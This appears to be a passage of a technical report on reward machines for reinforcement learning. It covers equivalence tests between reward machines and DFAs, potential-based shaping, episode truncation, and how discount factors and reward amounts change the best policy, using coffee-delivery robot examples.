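To check rewards instead of acceptance, the program compares the outputs ρ₁(p, σ) and ρ₂(q, σ) for every label σ at each pair (p, q). It stops if they differ and otherwise adds the next pair to the list as before. If the machines output different rewards on some trace, the first difference occurs on a transition out of a pair that the search visits, so the search cannot miss it.

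The program must compare the rewards on each pair of transitions before it checks whether it has already seen the resulting pair of states. For example, two machines can be built from the coffee DFA, one that gives a reward on every accepted prefix and one that gives a reward only on first entry. From "delivered", the label { } leads both machines back to "delivered", with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A program that skips transitions to known pairs would never compare these rewards (own example).

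Merging groups also works here, so the running time is the same. The bound on the shortest differing trace becomes n₁ + n₂ − 1, because a continuation of no labels produces no rewards and the splitting therefore starts one label later (own derivation). Rens and colleagues note that a finite set of test inputs can settle equivalence if the number of states has a known limit. For two four-state machines with four labels, the 16,384 traces of exactly seven labels are enough to settle it, since each run also shows the rewards on its shorter prefixes (own calculation).

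Neither the acceptance test nor the reward test can replace the other. The two-clause and co-safe coffee DFAs failed the acceptance test, but the reward machines built from them under the first-entry rule pass the reward test. Both machines output 1 on the first delivery and 0 everywhere else, including at the pair where one robot task is "broken" and the other "delivered". Under the every-accepted-prefix rule, the machines fail the reward test because on {c}, {o}, {d} one outputs 0, 1, 0 and the other outputs 0, 1, 1 (own calculation).

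If two machines pass the reward test, they agree on the value of every action in every environment. This follows from a result by Xu and colleagues, who apply the same definition to single states. They call two states equivalent if the machines output the same rewards from them on every continuation, and prove that the best expected return after any action is then the same from either state. Failing the test is less informative, because the trace on which the rewards differ may be one that the robot's environment can never produce.

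Both tests require complete machines. Xu and colleagues omit self-loops with a reward of 0 from a drawing, while Heemstra and colleagues complete an automaton by sending every missing transition to an extra rejecting state. Someone who mistakes one convention for the other will compare the wrong machines. If the program treats the end of an episode as a self-loop with a reward of 0, it will find a machine that stops after the delivery equivalent to one that continues and gives no further reward.

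Rounding can make equivalent machines look different. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, so a machine that adds up its amounts may not match one that stores the total. A small tolerance fixes this for the plain search. It is risky with merged groups, which assume that p matches r whenever both match q, because small differences can add up along the chain. Exact fractions avoid both problems (own observation).

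### Reading an accepted language off a reward machine

A reward machine outputs numbers and does not define an accepted language. Before running the acceptance test on one, a designer must choose a rule that sorts its traces into accepted and rejected.

One option is to mark some states as final and accept the traces that end in them. Xu and colleagues describe a subclass of reward machines with such states and outputs of 0 and 1. A transition outputs 1 exactly when it ends in a final state and is not a self-loop. A final state may not lie on any cycle except a self-loop.

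The other option is to use only the rewards and count a trace as accepted if its last reward is positive. This fits the convention of Rens and colleagues, who take the last output as the reward for the whole history.

The two readings can differ, as they do for the 2018 coffee machine. On the trace {c}, {o}, { }, the machine ends in "delivered" with a last reward of 0. If "delivered" is the marked state, the machine accepts this trace and has the same language as the co-safe formula. If the last reward decides acceptance, the machine rejects this trace and accepts only those that end at the first delivery (own calculation). The readings agree on all non-empty traces if the machine outputs a positive reward on exactly the transitions that end in a marked state, including self-loops. The every-accepted-prefix rule meets this condition when its reward is positive. The subclass of Xu and colleagues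 does not, unless the episode ends when the machine reaches a final state.

If acceptance depends on the last reward, two machines that output the same rewards must accept the same non-empty traces, but they may accept different ones if acceptance depends on marked states. The first-entry machines for the two coffee formulas are an example of the second case.

Judging success by whether the last reward is positive can count unfinished tasks as successful when a machine also rewards progress. In the treasure hunt of Rens and colleagues, an agent receives 10 for getting a map, 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for finding the treasure and 180 for selling it. All four rewards are positive, so an agent that has only got the map counts as successful. A designer could accept only traces with a last reward of at least 180, but this threshold would then be another part of the specification.

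### What acceptance discards

Suppose a reward machine has k different reward values. For each value r, let L(r) be the set of non-empty traces whose last reward is r. Each L(r) is a regular language, meaning that some DFA accepts exactly that set. The DFA tracks the machine's state and whether the last reward was r, so it needs at most twice as many states as the machine (own derivation).

Every non-empty trace belongs to exactly one of the k languages L(r). The reward at step i of a trace is the r whose language contains the trace's first i labels. Two reward machines are therefore reward-sequence equivalent exactly when they have the same L(r) for every r.

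Acceptance by last reward merges the k languages into two sets, one for positive rewards and one for the rest. This preserves whether the reward at each step was positive, but discards the size of positive rewards and the difference between no reward and a penalty. If there are only two reward values, exactly one of them positive, the merge loses only the numbers themselves.

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, describe the same contrast as a difference between classifiers. An acceptor sorts sequences into two classes, while a Moore machine with more than two output symbols sorts them into several.

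Rewards also lose information, because different formulas can give the same reward. If one formula gives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and another gives 1 for delivering mail, the reward alone does not show which delivery took place, although the DFAs record it. De Giacomo and colleagues use this to reduce the number of states. They merge the DFAs for several formulas into one machine and then minimise it by its outputs. The result is never larger than the minimal automaton that tracks each formula, and it can be exponentially smaller.

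A program can also run both tests by minimising the two specifications and checking whether the results match. It minimises DFAs for the acceptance test and Mealy machines for the reward test. This works because, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, each accepted language has only one minimal DFA and each input-output behaviour has only one minimal Mealy machine, apart from the names of the states.

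### Putting the rewards into the labels

DFA tools can compare reward machines without losing information if the rewards become part of the input. Xu and colleagues (Lemma 3) convert a reward machine with n states into a DFA with n + 1 states that reads label-reward traces, in which each symbol is a pair (σ, r) of a label and a reward.

- The DFA keeps all n states of the reward machine, and all of them are accepting.
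- If the machine would output r on reading σ, the DFA follows the machine's transition.
- If the machine would output anything else, the DFA moves to an extra rejecting state and stays there.

The DFA accepts a label-reward trace exactly when the reward machine outputs those rewards on those labels. The DFA for the 2018 coffee machine accepts ({c}, 0), ({o}, 1) and rejects ({c}, 0), ({o}, 0), because the delivery earns a reward of 1.

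Two reward machines are reward-sequence equivalent exactly when their encoded DFAs accept the same language. Each symbol in that language pairs a label with a reward, so the acceptance test also compares rewards. The lemma allows any real number as a reward, which would give infinitely many symbols, but a program can restrict the symbols to rewards that occur in at least one of the two machines. With four labels and three reward values, there are twelve symbols (own calculation).

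Testing inclusion in one direction is enough for encoded DFAs. Each reward machine assigns exactly one reward sequence to each trace, so if every label-reward trace of the first machine also belongs to the second, the two machines cannot differ (own derivation).

The direct search takes less computation because it does not have to try every reward with every label. The encoding lets us use existing software and theorems for DFAs. Xu and colleagues use it to extend the bound on differing traces from DFAs to reward machines.

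### Coffee or mail

Suppose the robot has to make one delivery, of either coffee or mail. It can carry only one item and keeps the first one it picks up. The labels are { }, {c} for picking up coffee, {m} for picking up mail and {o} for reaching the office. There are no decorations. This example and the calculations below are original to this report.

If both deliveries earn a reward of 1, the machine needs only three states. Picking up either item moves it from "start" to "carrying", and reaching the office then moves it to "done" with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0.

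If the reward is 1 for coffee and 5 for mail, the machine needs the four states in this table. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | { } | {c} | {m} | {o} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start, 0 | with coffee, 0 | with mail, 0 | start, 0 |
| with coffee | with coffee, 0 | with coffee, 0 | with coffee, 0 | done, 1 |
| with mail | with mail, 0 | with mail, 0 | with mail, 0 | done, 5 |
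| done | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

No smaller machine gives these rewards, because any two of the four states output different rewards on some continuation. On {o}, "with coffee" outputs 1, "with mail" outputs 5, and both "start" and "done" output 0. On {c}, {o}, "start" outputs 0, 1 and "done" outputs 0, 0.

Changing the reward from 1 to 5 does not change which traces are accepted. With "done" as the marked state, both machines accept the traces in which an office visit follows a pickup. If acceptance depends on the last reward instead, both accept the traces that end at the first such visit. Comparing rewards reveals the difference on the trace {m}, {o}, where one machine outputs 0, 1 and the other outputs 0, 5.

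A program can lose reward information if it minimises the specification as a DFA before attaching the rewards. "With coffee" and "with mail" give the same verdict on every continuation, so the program correctly merges them into "carrying". The transition from "carrying" to "done" can then have only one reward. A reward of 1 is too low for mail, 5 is too high for coffee, and 3 is wrong for both. Changing the rewards later can't fix this, because the state no longer records which item the robot picked up. Many automaton libraries minimise by default, so the merge can happen even if the user didn't request it.

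The safe order is to attach the rewards first and then minimise the result as a Mealy machine. Minimising the encoded DFA is also safe. Camacho and colleagues' construction with separate formulas for coffee and mail is safe too, even if a program minimises each formula's DFA, because the two languages remain separate. If each formula is true only at the moment of its first delivery, the two DFAs need four states each, and the combined machine has six reachable states. Minimising by rewards leaves four states if the rewards are 1 and 5, and three if both are 1.

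Some comparisons of reward machines fall between acceptance and exact equality. Hsiung and colleagues define order-respecting equivalence, which requires two machines to rank every pair of sequences the same way by final output. Changing the mail reward from 5 to 2 preserves this equivalence, because mail still earns more than coffee, which earns more than nothing. The same change can reverse a comparison of total rewards. If the task rewarded every delivery, with coffee at 1, three coffees would be worth less than one mail delivery at 5 but more than one at 2, ignoring discounting.

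### Random rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a mining task with the same structure as the coffee-or-mail task. The agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to the marketplace. The paper's ordinary reward machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but its worked example of a platinum delivery lists a final reward of 1. Comparing accepted traces would not reveal this error.

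Purity and market prices vary, so the payment is random. A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution on each transition, and the agent receives a reward drawn from it. The next state still depends only on the current state and the label. Comparing rewards from single runs can't establish whether two machines are equivalent, because even identical machines would usually produce different rewards.

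Corazza and colleagues instead call two such machines equivalent in expectation if their output distributions have the same mean on every trace and at every step. They prove that equivalent machines induce the same optimal policy in the same environment. This holds because an expected return is a discounted sum of expected rewards, so it depends only on the mean of each distribution.

If the distributions are known, one can easily run the test by replacing each with its mean and using the pair search to compare the resulting ordinary reward machines (own observation). A mail reward drawn uniformly from 4 to 6 then counts as equal to a fixed reward of 5. The means must agree for each trace. A machine that gives 3 for either item therefore does not match one that gives 1 for coffee and 5 for mail, even if the robot delivers both equally often and receives the same average reward from each machine.

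Random rewards also affect which traces count as accepted. If the reward for a delivery is drawn uniformly from −1 to 3, it is positive with probability 3/4, so the last-reward rule can accept a trace on one run and reject it on another. Using marked states or the sign of the mean reward instead gives the same answer on every run (own example).

If the distributions are unknown, the observed rewards give weaker evidence. Corazza and colleagues call a label-reward trace consistent with a machine if each observed reward lies within a known noise bound of the mean the machine predicts. Machines that predict different means can therefore be consistent with the same trace. In their example, one reward is drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0 to 1. The noise bound is 0.5, half the width of the wider range. A predicted mean of 0.5 is then consistent with every possible draw from both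 distributions, although the true mean of the narrower one is 0.15. The paper's learning method therefore assumes that two distributions have the same mean if all their possible draws lie within the noise bound of a single value.

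## Reward differences that leave the best policy unchanged

Many differences that make two machines fail the reward test don't affect what the agent should do. A designer who wants to replace one machine with another may therefore need only policy equivalence, meaning that both machines make the same behaviour optimal in a given environment. Some differences preserve policy equivalence in every environment, and the designer can detect these by solving a small system of linear equations.

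### Scaling and delay

Multiplying every reward by a constant k > 0 multiplies the return of every history, and therefore the expected return of every policy, by k. The policies keep their ranking. A negative k would reverse the ranking, and k = 0 would make all policies equally good.

A uniform delay has a similar effect. If a machine gives every reward d steps later, each reward is discounted d more times, so every return is multiplied by γᵈ. Camacho and colleagues delay rewards this way in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, where each time step has three parts and every reward is held back until the last.

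The delay must be the same for all rewards, and the episode must last long enough for them to arrive. If the episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee, a machine that gives the delivery reward one step late never gives it (own observation).

Adding the same amount b to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the run never ends and γ is below 1, because every return then rises by b/(1 − γ). It can change the best policy if the robot's actions determine when the episode ends. With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a robot that delivers the coffee in two steps and stops gets a return of 1.28, while one that idles forever gets 2 (own calculation).

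### Potential-based shaping

A much larger family of harmless changes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign a number Φ(x), called a potential, to every state x and change each reward r to

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is potential-based shaping. The potentials can be any numbers, but designers usually choose them to guide the agent before it first completes the task.

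Simpler bonuses for progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With potentials, the agent would have lost as much reward by driving away from the goal as it gained by driving towards it.

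The proof adds up the shaped rewards along a history. Suppose that the history passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_N and earns the rewards r₁, …, r_N, with return G. The shaped return is

G′ = (r₁ + γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(r₂ + γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(r_N + γΦ(x_N) − Φ(x_N₋₁))

The potential of x₁ appears as +γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket and as −γΦ(x₁) in the second term, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which leaves

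G′ = G + γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(x₀), because x₀ is set before it acts. In a run that never ends, γᴺΦ(x_N) shrinks to 0 as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(x₀).

Klassen gives a different proof using the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ of the current state from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards. Shaping therefore lowers every value by the potential of its state. The same holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best one before shaping still falls 0.05 short afterwards.

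For a reward machine, the states in the proof are the pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of the product MDP, and the potential can be a function of the machine state u alone. Ng and colleagues already tried something close to this in an experiment where an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state recorded which flags the agent had, and the potential rose by an equal amount for each subgoal.

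### The potential where an episode ends

If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(x_N) remains in the return. The agent's behaviour can affect both where and when the episode stops, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, the best policy under the shaped rewards ends in the state whose original reward is 0.

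The remedy is to use a potential of 0 wherever a history stops, including at states where the training code stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ points out that such a state can keep its usual potential in histories that continue past it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues state a weaker condition, that all terminal states have the same potential. This is enough when γ = 1 and every episode reaches a terminal state, because the leftover term is then the same for all episodes. With discounting, the leftover term also depends on when the episode ends. If γ = 0.9 and every terminal state of the coffee task has a potential of −2, a delivery at step N adds 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ − 2 × 0.9ᴺ = −0.8 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ to the return, so the robot does better if it never delivers the coffee (own calculation).

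### Other changes when the environment is unknown

Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that adding a term that is not a difference of potentials makes a worse policy look best in some environment with some original reward function. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping are therefore the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

Any other change alters the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily in every one. As Grześ notes, the theorem's proof constructs particular transition probabilities for which the best policy changes. A designer who knows the actual transition probabilities may find other changes that are safe with those probabilities.

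The theorem also allows the original rewards to vary, but both reward functions are fixed when someone compares two machines. The conclusion still holds if the environment can be anything and runs never end (own derivation). An environment can offer the agent a choice between two traces, or between gambles over traces. If the same choices are best under both machines in all such environments, all gambles have the same ranking under both. By a standard result of expected utility theory, the machines' returns then satisfy G₂ = kG₁ + c on every trace, with k above 0. The same relation holds for the continuations from any pair of machine states, with a constant that depends on the pair. If the pair's potential is set to minus this constant, the machines differ only by scaling and shaping.

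### A linear test for two machines

To run the test, a program visits the same pairs of states as in the reward test, but does not stop when the rewards differ. For each transition out of a pair, it writes down the equation

r₂ = k·r₁ + γΦ(next pair) − Φ(current pair)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two machines. The unknowns are k and one potential for each pair. Twenty pairs and four labels give 80 equations in 21 unknowns. If episodes can end at a pair, the program also requires Φ = 0 there. A linear solver then determines whether there is a solution with k above 0 (own construction).

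A solution is enough to establish policy equivalence in every environment. Adding up the equations along a history cancels the potentials in between, exactly as before, and leaves

G₂ = k·G₁ − Φ(initial pair)

Every policy's expected return changes in this same way, so the machines rank all policies identically.

When γ is below 1, a label that leaves a pair unchanged gives an equation with only one potential, so loops make the equations easy to solve by hand. When γ = 1, the potentials cancel around any cycle, so the second machine's rewards around the cycle must add up to k times the first machine's. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express this condition by requiring the shaping term to add up to 0 around every cycle.

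The test also covers delayed rewards. Suppose the first machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot delivers the coffee, and the second gives it one step later. The second machine needs an additional state, "delivered but unrewarded". With γ = 0.9, the equations give k = 0.9, a potential of −1 for the pair that includes this state, and 0 for all other pairs (own calculation). A potential that depended only on the first machine's state would not work, because that machine is in "delivered" both before and after the late reward.

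Two of the payment rules also pass the test for the co-safe version of the coffee task, which never leaves "delivered", if runs never end. With γ = 0.9, rewarding every accepted prefix gives ten times the return of rewarding only the first entry, and the solution has k = 10 and a potential of −10 in "delivered". The two rules fail the test for the two-clause formula. The loop in "delivered" still requires a potential of −10 there, but the transition from "delivered" to "broken", which has reward 0 in both machines, requires it to be 0. The rules do differ for this formula, since breaking the decoration after the delivery stops the rewards under the every-prefix rule but doesn't change the return under the first-entry rule (own calculation).

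If labels can occur in any order and runs never end, a failed test shows that some environment separates the machines, but the robot's own environment may not. In the coffee-or-mail task, suppose the reward for mail falls from 5 to 2 and the reward for coffee stays at 1. Every state has a loop with reward 0 in both machines, so all potentials must be 0. The coffee reward then requires k = 1 and the mail reward requires k = 0.4, so the equations have no solution. But if the two items are equally easy to fetch, the robot should choose mail under either machine. If the building has no mail, the designer can drop the equations for {m}, and the rest have the solution k = 1 (own calculation).

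### The shaped office machine

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues apply potential-based shaping to the coffee task with γ = 0.9. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next label. From "carrying", the best label is {o}, which gives a reward of 1, so the value of "carrying" is 1.0. "Start" is one step further away, so its value is 0.9. "Delivered" and "broken" have a value of 0 because no more reward follows them. The potentials are the negatives of these values, which gives −0.9 for "start", −1.0 for "carrying", and 0 for "delivered" and "broken".

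The table applies the linear test to the original and shaped machines. The first five rows determine k and the potentials, and the last three check them (own calculation from the published rewards).

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Result of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to start | 0 | 0.09 | Φ(start) = −0.9 |
| carrying to carrying | 0 | 0.1 | Φ(carrying) = −1.0 |
| delivered to delivered | 0 | 0 | Φ(delivered) = 0 |
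| broken to broken | 0 | 0 | Φ(broken) = 0 |
| carrying to delivered | 1 | 2 | k = 1 |
| start to carrying | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × (−1.0) + 0.9 = 0, as required |
| start to broken | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, as required |
| carrying to broken | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1.0 = 1, as required |

Shaping adds 0.9, which is minus the potential of "start", to the return of every history. The two machines therefore make the same policies optimal, even though the shaped one gives a reward of 0.9 for stepping on a decoration from "start". For example, the return for completing the task in two steps rises from 0.9 to 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the return for breaking a decoration immediately rises from 0 to 0.9.

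Camacho and colleagues explain the reward for breaking a decoration by saying that the robot gets no further reward afterwards, whereas it can accumulate reward by avoiding decorations. However, a robot that avoids them by idling in "start" forever collects 0.09 per step, for a return of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration. The two returns were also equal under the original machine. Under both machines, delivering the coffee gives a higher return than either.

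Similarly, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the increase in reward from 0.09 to 0.1 per idle step as an incentive to collect coffee. But collecting coffee and then idling forever also returns 0.9, so the total return provides no such incentive (own calculation). Any benefit has to come from how the increase affects learning, not from how it affects which policy is best.

The shaped machine also shows that two machines can provide the same incentives while rewarding different traces. It gives a positive reward on the last step of { } (idling) and {d} (breaking a decoration), both of which the coffee formula rejects. If we treated a positive last reward as acceptance, the machine would appear to accept both traces.

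Reversing the sign of the potentials gives another equivalent machine. Klassen suggests choosing potentials close to the optimal values, which here are 0.9, 1.0, 0 and 0. Breaking a decoration from "start" then gives a reward of −0.9, idling there gives −0.09 per step, and every return is 0.9 lower than in the original. The two shaped machines have the same best policies, although one rewards a broken decoration and the other penalises it (own calculation).

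A designer might still prefer to remove the reward for a broken decoration by giving "broken" its own potential. With a potential of −1, entering "broken" from "start" gives a reward of 0. The loop in "broken" then gives 0.1 on every later step, and these discounted rewards add up to the same 0.9 (own calculation). If the episode ends as soon as the decoration breaks, the agent never receives these later rewards, and the new potential acts as a real penalty.

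The shaped rewards are only guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged for the discount factor used to compute them. If someone copies the numbers in the table and trains with γ = 0.99, a robot can collect 0.1 per step forever by holding the coffee, for a discounted total of 10, while delivering it earns a reward of 2 (own calculation).

### Cutting episodes after ten steps

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose that it stops the coffee task after ten steps and treats the cut as the true end of the episode, but leaves the shaped rewards as they are. A robot that is still in "start" at the cut ends with a potential of −0.9 instead of 0. Its return is

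0.9 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.586

Breaking a decoration still returns 0.9, because "broken" has a potential of 0. The table compares four histories, using my own calculations. Idling continues forever unless the history is cut off.

| History | Original, with or without the cut | Shaped, no cut | Shaped, uncorrected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office, in two steps | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
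| Idling | 0 | 0.9 | 0.586 |
| Coffee on the first step, then idling | 0 | 0.9 | 0.551 |

Under the original machine, idling and breaking a decoration earn the same total reward. With the uncorrected cut, the best policy for a robot too far from the coffee to finish in ten steps is to look for a decoration to break. Picking up the coffee without delivering it is now worse than doing nothing.

The cut can also make the robot give up a possible delivery. Suppose it holds the coffee with one step left and can either try an office door that opens with probability p or step on a decoration. Under the original machine, trying the door is better for any p above 0. Under the shaped machine with the uncorrected cut, trying the door is worth 2p + 0.1(1 − p) and stepping on the decoration is worth 1, so the robot should step on the decoration if p is below about 0.47 (own example).

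The simplest correction is to set the next potential to 0 on the last step. An idle last step in "start" then gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.09, so the return from idling is again 0.9. At the office door, a failed attempt gives 1 instead of 0.1, so the attempt is worth 1 + p and is again better than breaking the decoration. Camacho and colleagues include this correction in their finite-horizon construction, where the agent must end with a special action whose shaping term subtracts the previous potential without adding a new one.

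Setting the last shaping term to 0 is not enough. Grześ had proposed this in earlier work, but explains in the 2017 paper that it only moves the problem to the state before the end. In the office machine, if the episode ends at the delivery and the delivery earns only its original reward of 1, every delivery returns 0.9, however long it takes. Idling forever also returns 0.9 if the episode is never cut off, so the robot no longer has a reason to deliver the coffee (own calculation for both returns).

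A learner can also treat the cut as a pause in the data instead of the end of the task. A Q-learning update normally includes the estimated value of the next state, but omits it after a terminal step. If the code keeps this value at the cut, the shaping guarantee still applies, but to the task without a time limit (own observation). The best policy for that task may differ from the best policy for a robot that really has only ten steps, so the designer should decide whether the limit is part of the task.

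## Reward differences that change the best policy

Reward differences other than scaling and shaping can change the best policy. In the examples below, the accepted traces stay the same while the discount factor, the rule for giving rewards or the reward amounts change.

### A safe route and a fast route

Suppose the robot is holding the coffee and can take one of two routes to the office. The safe route always succeeds, at step 20. The fast route succeeds at step 5 with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot breaks a decoration at step 5 and can no longer complete the task. The robot receives a reward of 1 once, when it delivers the coffee (own example).

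Without discounting, each route's expected return is its probability of success, 1 for the safe route and 0.8 for the fast one, so the safe route is better. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 for the safe route and 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.525 for the fast one. The robot should now take the fast route, although it fails one time in five. The formula, the DFA and the reward machine are unchanged. Only the discount factor is different, and designers often set it in the training code rather than the specification.

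The two routes are equally good when γ¹⁵ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.985, so the robot should take the safe route at γ = 0.99 and the fast one at γ = 0.98. If the safe route took 200 steps, the discount factor γ would have to exceed 0.9988 for the safe route to be better. This threshold approaches 1 as the safe route gets longer, so no value below 1 is high enough for every building (own calculation).

The discounted return is still a probability of success, but for a task with a random deadline, which the coffee formula does not include. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets a discounted reward for reaching a target as the probability of reaching it before such a deadline. With γ = 0.9, this is like an episode that has a 10% chance of being cancelled after every step, so the cancellation comes after ten steps on average (own calculation). The safe route's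 0.135 is the probability that the robot gets to the office before the cancellation.

A penalty for breaking the decoration can reverse the choice again. With a penalty of p, the fast route returns 0.525 − 0.131p, which is less than the safe route's 0.135 once p exceeds about 2.97. If the safe route is closed, a penalty above 4 makes the fast route worse than staying put, which returns 0, so the robot never tries a delivery that would succeed four times out of five (own calculation).

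Designers also penalize each step to make the agent hurry, but with discounting this can stop it from finishing at all. Hansen (2012) points out in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that a policy that cycles forever has a finite discounted penalty, which may be lower than that of the best policy that is sure to reach the goal. For example, suppose a robot that has to reach an office is penalized 1 for each step it waits and 2 for each step it walks, with γ = 0.9. Waiting forever gives a total discounted penalty of 10, while walking 20 steps to the office gives 17.6. Waiting has the lower penalty whenever the office is at least seven steps away. Without discounting, waiting forever has an infinite penalty, so the robot should walk (own example).

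### Rewards that repeat

A specification gives 1 for "no decoration broken" and 5 for delivering coffee, which ends the episode. The robot can deliver at step 4 without risk. Under the every-accepted-prefix rule with γ = 0.9, it then receives 1, 1, 1, 6, for a return of 7.084. If it never delivers or breaks anything, it receives 1 forever, for a return of 10, so the best policy is not to deliver the coffee. If the same rewards are given only at the end of the episode, delivering is better because it returns 6 × 0.729 = 4.374, while never delivering returns 0 (own example).

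A delivery gives up all later rewards for unbroken decorations. At the time of the delivery, these are worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so the delivery reward has to exceed 9, whichever step it comes on. With γ = 0.99, it has to exceed 99. Raising the discount factor made the robot choose the safe route in the earlier example, but here it increases the delivery reward needed (own calculation).

Rules about what an agent must not do are especially prone to this. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) applies the every-accepted-prefix rule to LTLf and LDLf formulas that restrain an agent's behaviour. With a formula of the form "always not d", the agent then earns the reward on every step until it violates the formula, so it may have a reason to prolong the episode (own observation).

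Repeating the reward can also change which route is best. In the table (own calculations), "every step" means that the robot receives a reward of 1 at the delivery and again on every later step.

| Reward for the delivery | Safe route | Fast route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.8 | safe |
| Once, γ = 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.525 | fast |
| Once, γ = 0.9, with a penalty of 3 for failure | 0.135 | 0.131 | safe |
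| Every step, γ = 1, 50-step episode | 31 | 36.8 | fast |
| Every step, γ = 1, 100-step episode | 81 | 76.8 | safe |
| Every step, γ = 0.9, no end | 1.35 | 5.25 | fast |

Without discounting, the safe route is better at any episode length if the reward is given once. If the reward is given repeatedly, the fast route is better in any episode shorter than 79 steps, because an early delivery collects more rewards. As before, when acceptance is permanent and the run never ends, repeating the reward multiplies every return by the same factor, so the last row is ten times the second.

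Some tasks never end, such as patrolling a building. The usual specification for them is a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The natural reward is 1 for each such visit. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which this goes wrong for almost every discount factor. Action a always leads to a cycle that visits an accepting state on every second step. Action b leads to a cycle that does so on every step, but with probability 0.01 it leads to a dead end instead. The returns are

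a: 1/(1 − γ²)  b: 0.99/(1 − γ)

Action b has the higher return for every γ above about 0.01, although only action a is sure to satisfy the specification. As γ approaches 1, the return of b rises to almost twice that of a (own calculation).

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a similar case in the office grid. A robot patrols the four corner rooms A, B, C and D and receives a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the way from A to B. The robot can reach B the other way, through D and C, and then retrace its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but shortens every later round.

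If the four sides are equally long and the repair takes no time, a round is six sides long on the safe plan and four on the risky one. The risky plan's return is then at least 20% higher for every discount factor. Averaging the reward over time also favours the risky plan, which completes 0.8 × 1/4 = 1/5 of a round per side, compared with 1/6 for the safe plan (own calculation). Hahn and colleagues trace the problem to the difference between maximising expected total reward and maximising the probability that the reward is positive.

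### Amounts for tasks that compete

In the coffee-or-mail task, lowering the mail reward from 5 to 2 did not matter while both items were equally easy to fetch. Now suppose the robot can deliver coffee at step 4 or mail at step 12 but has time for only one. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, coffee returns 0.729. Mail returns 1.569 if its reward is 5 and 0.628 if its reward is 2, so the robot should fetch mail in the first case and coffee in the second. The choice changes at a mail reward of about 2.32 (own example).

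The reward amounts can also change the best choice without discounting. If the mail is ready only 40% of the time, going for it has an expected reward of 2 when mail earns 5 and 0.8 when mail earns 2, while coffee always earns 1 (own calculation). The robot should therefore go for the mail when the reward is 5, despite a 60% chance of delivering nothing, and choose coffee when the reward is 2. If only acceptance mattered, it should always choose coffee, which is certain to succeed.

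Combining several formulas still requires weights, even when success is measured by acceptance. In the game of Jothimurugan and colleagues, four cars at a road intersection each have their own specification, and at most three can succeed. The paper measures social welfare as the average of the cars' satisfaction probabilities. This weights the cars equally, so the measure is 3/4 whichever car fails. A designer who considers one car's task more urgent would need unequal weights (own observation).

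### Satisfaction probability as the objective

One response to these reversals is to maximise the probability that the agent satisfies the formula, instead of maximising returns. This probability is well defined once the environment, the policy and the rule for ending an episode are fixed. It requires no reward amounts, rule for giving rewards or discount factor. Two formulas with the same accepted language have the same satisfaction probability under every policy, so a designer with this objective can safely replace one with the other (own derivation).

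A reward of 1 under the end-of-episode rule, with no discounting, expresses the same objective, because the expected return then equals the probability of acceptance. Jothimurugan and colleagues' +1 and −1 machine gives the same total, but they run it for one step past the time limit because its reward depends on the states before a move and so arrives one step late.

In planning, the corresponding problem is called MAXPROB. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) formulates it as minimising the undiscounted total cost, where reaching the goal has a cost of −1 and every other move has a cost of 0. The states whose lowest possible total is 0 are the dead ends, from which no policy can reach the goal.

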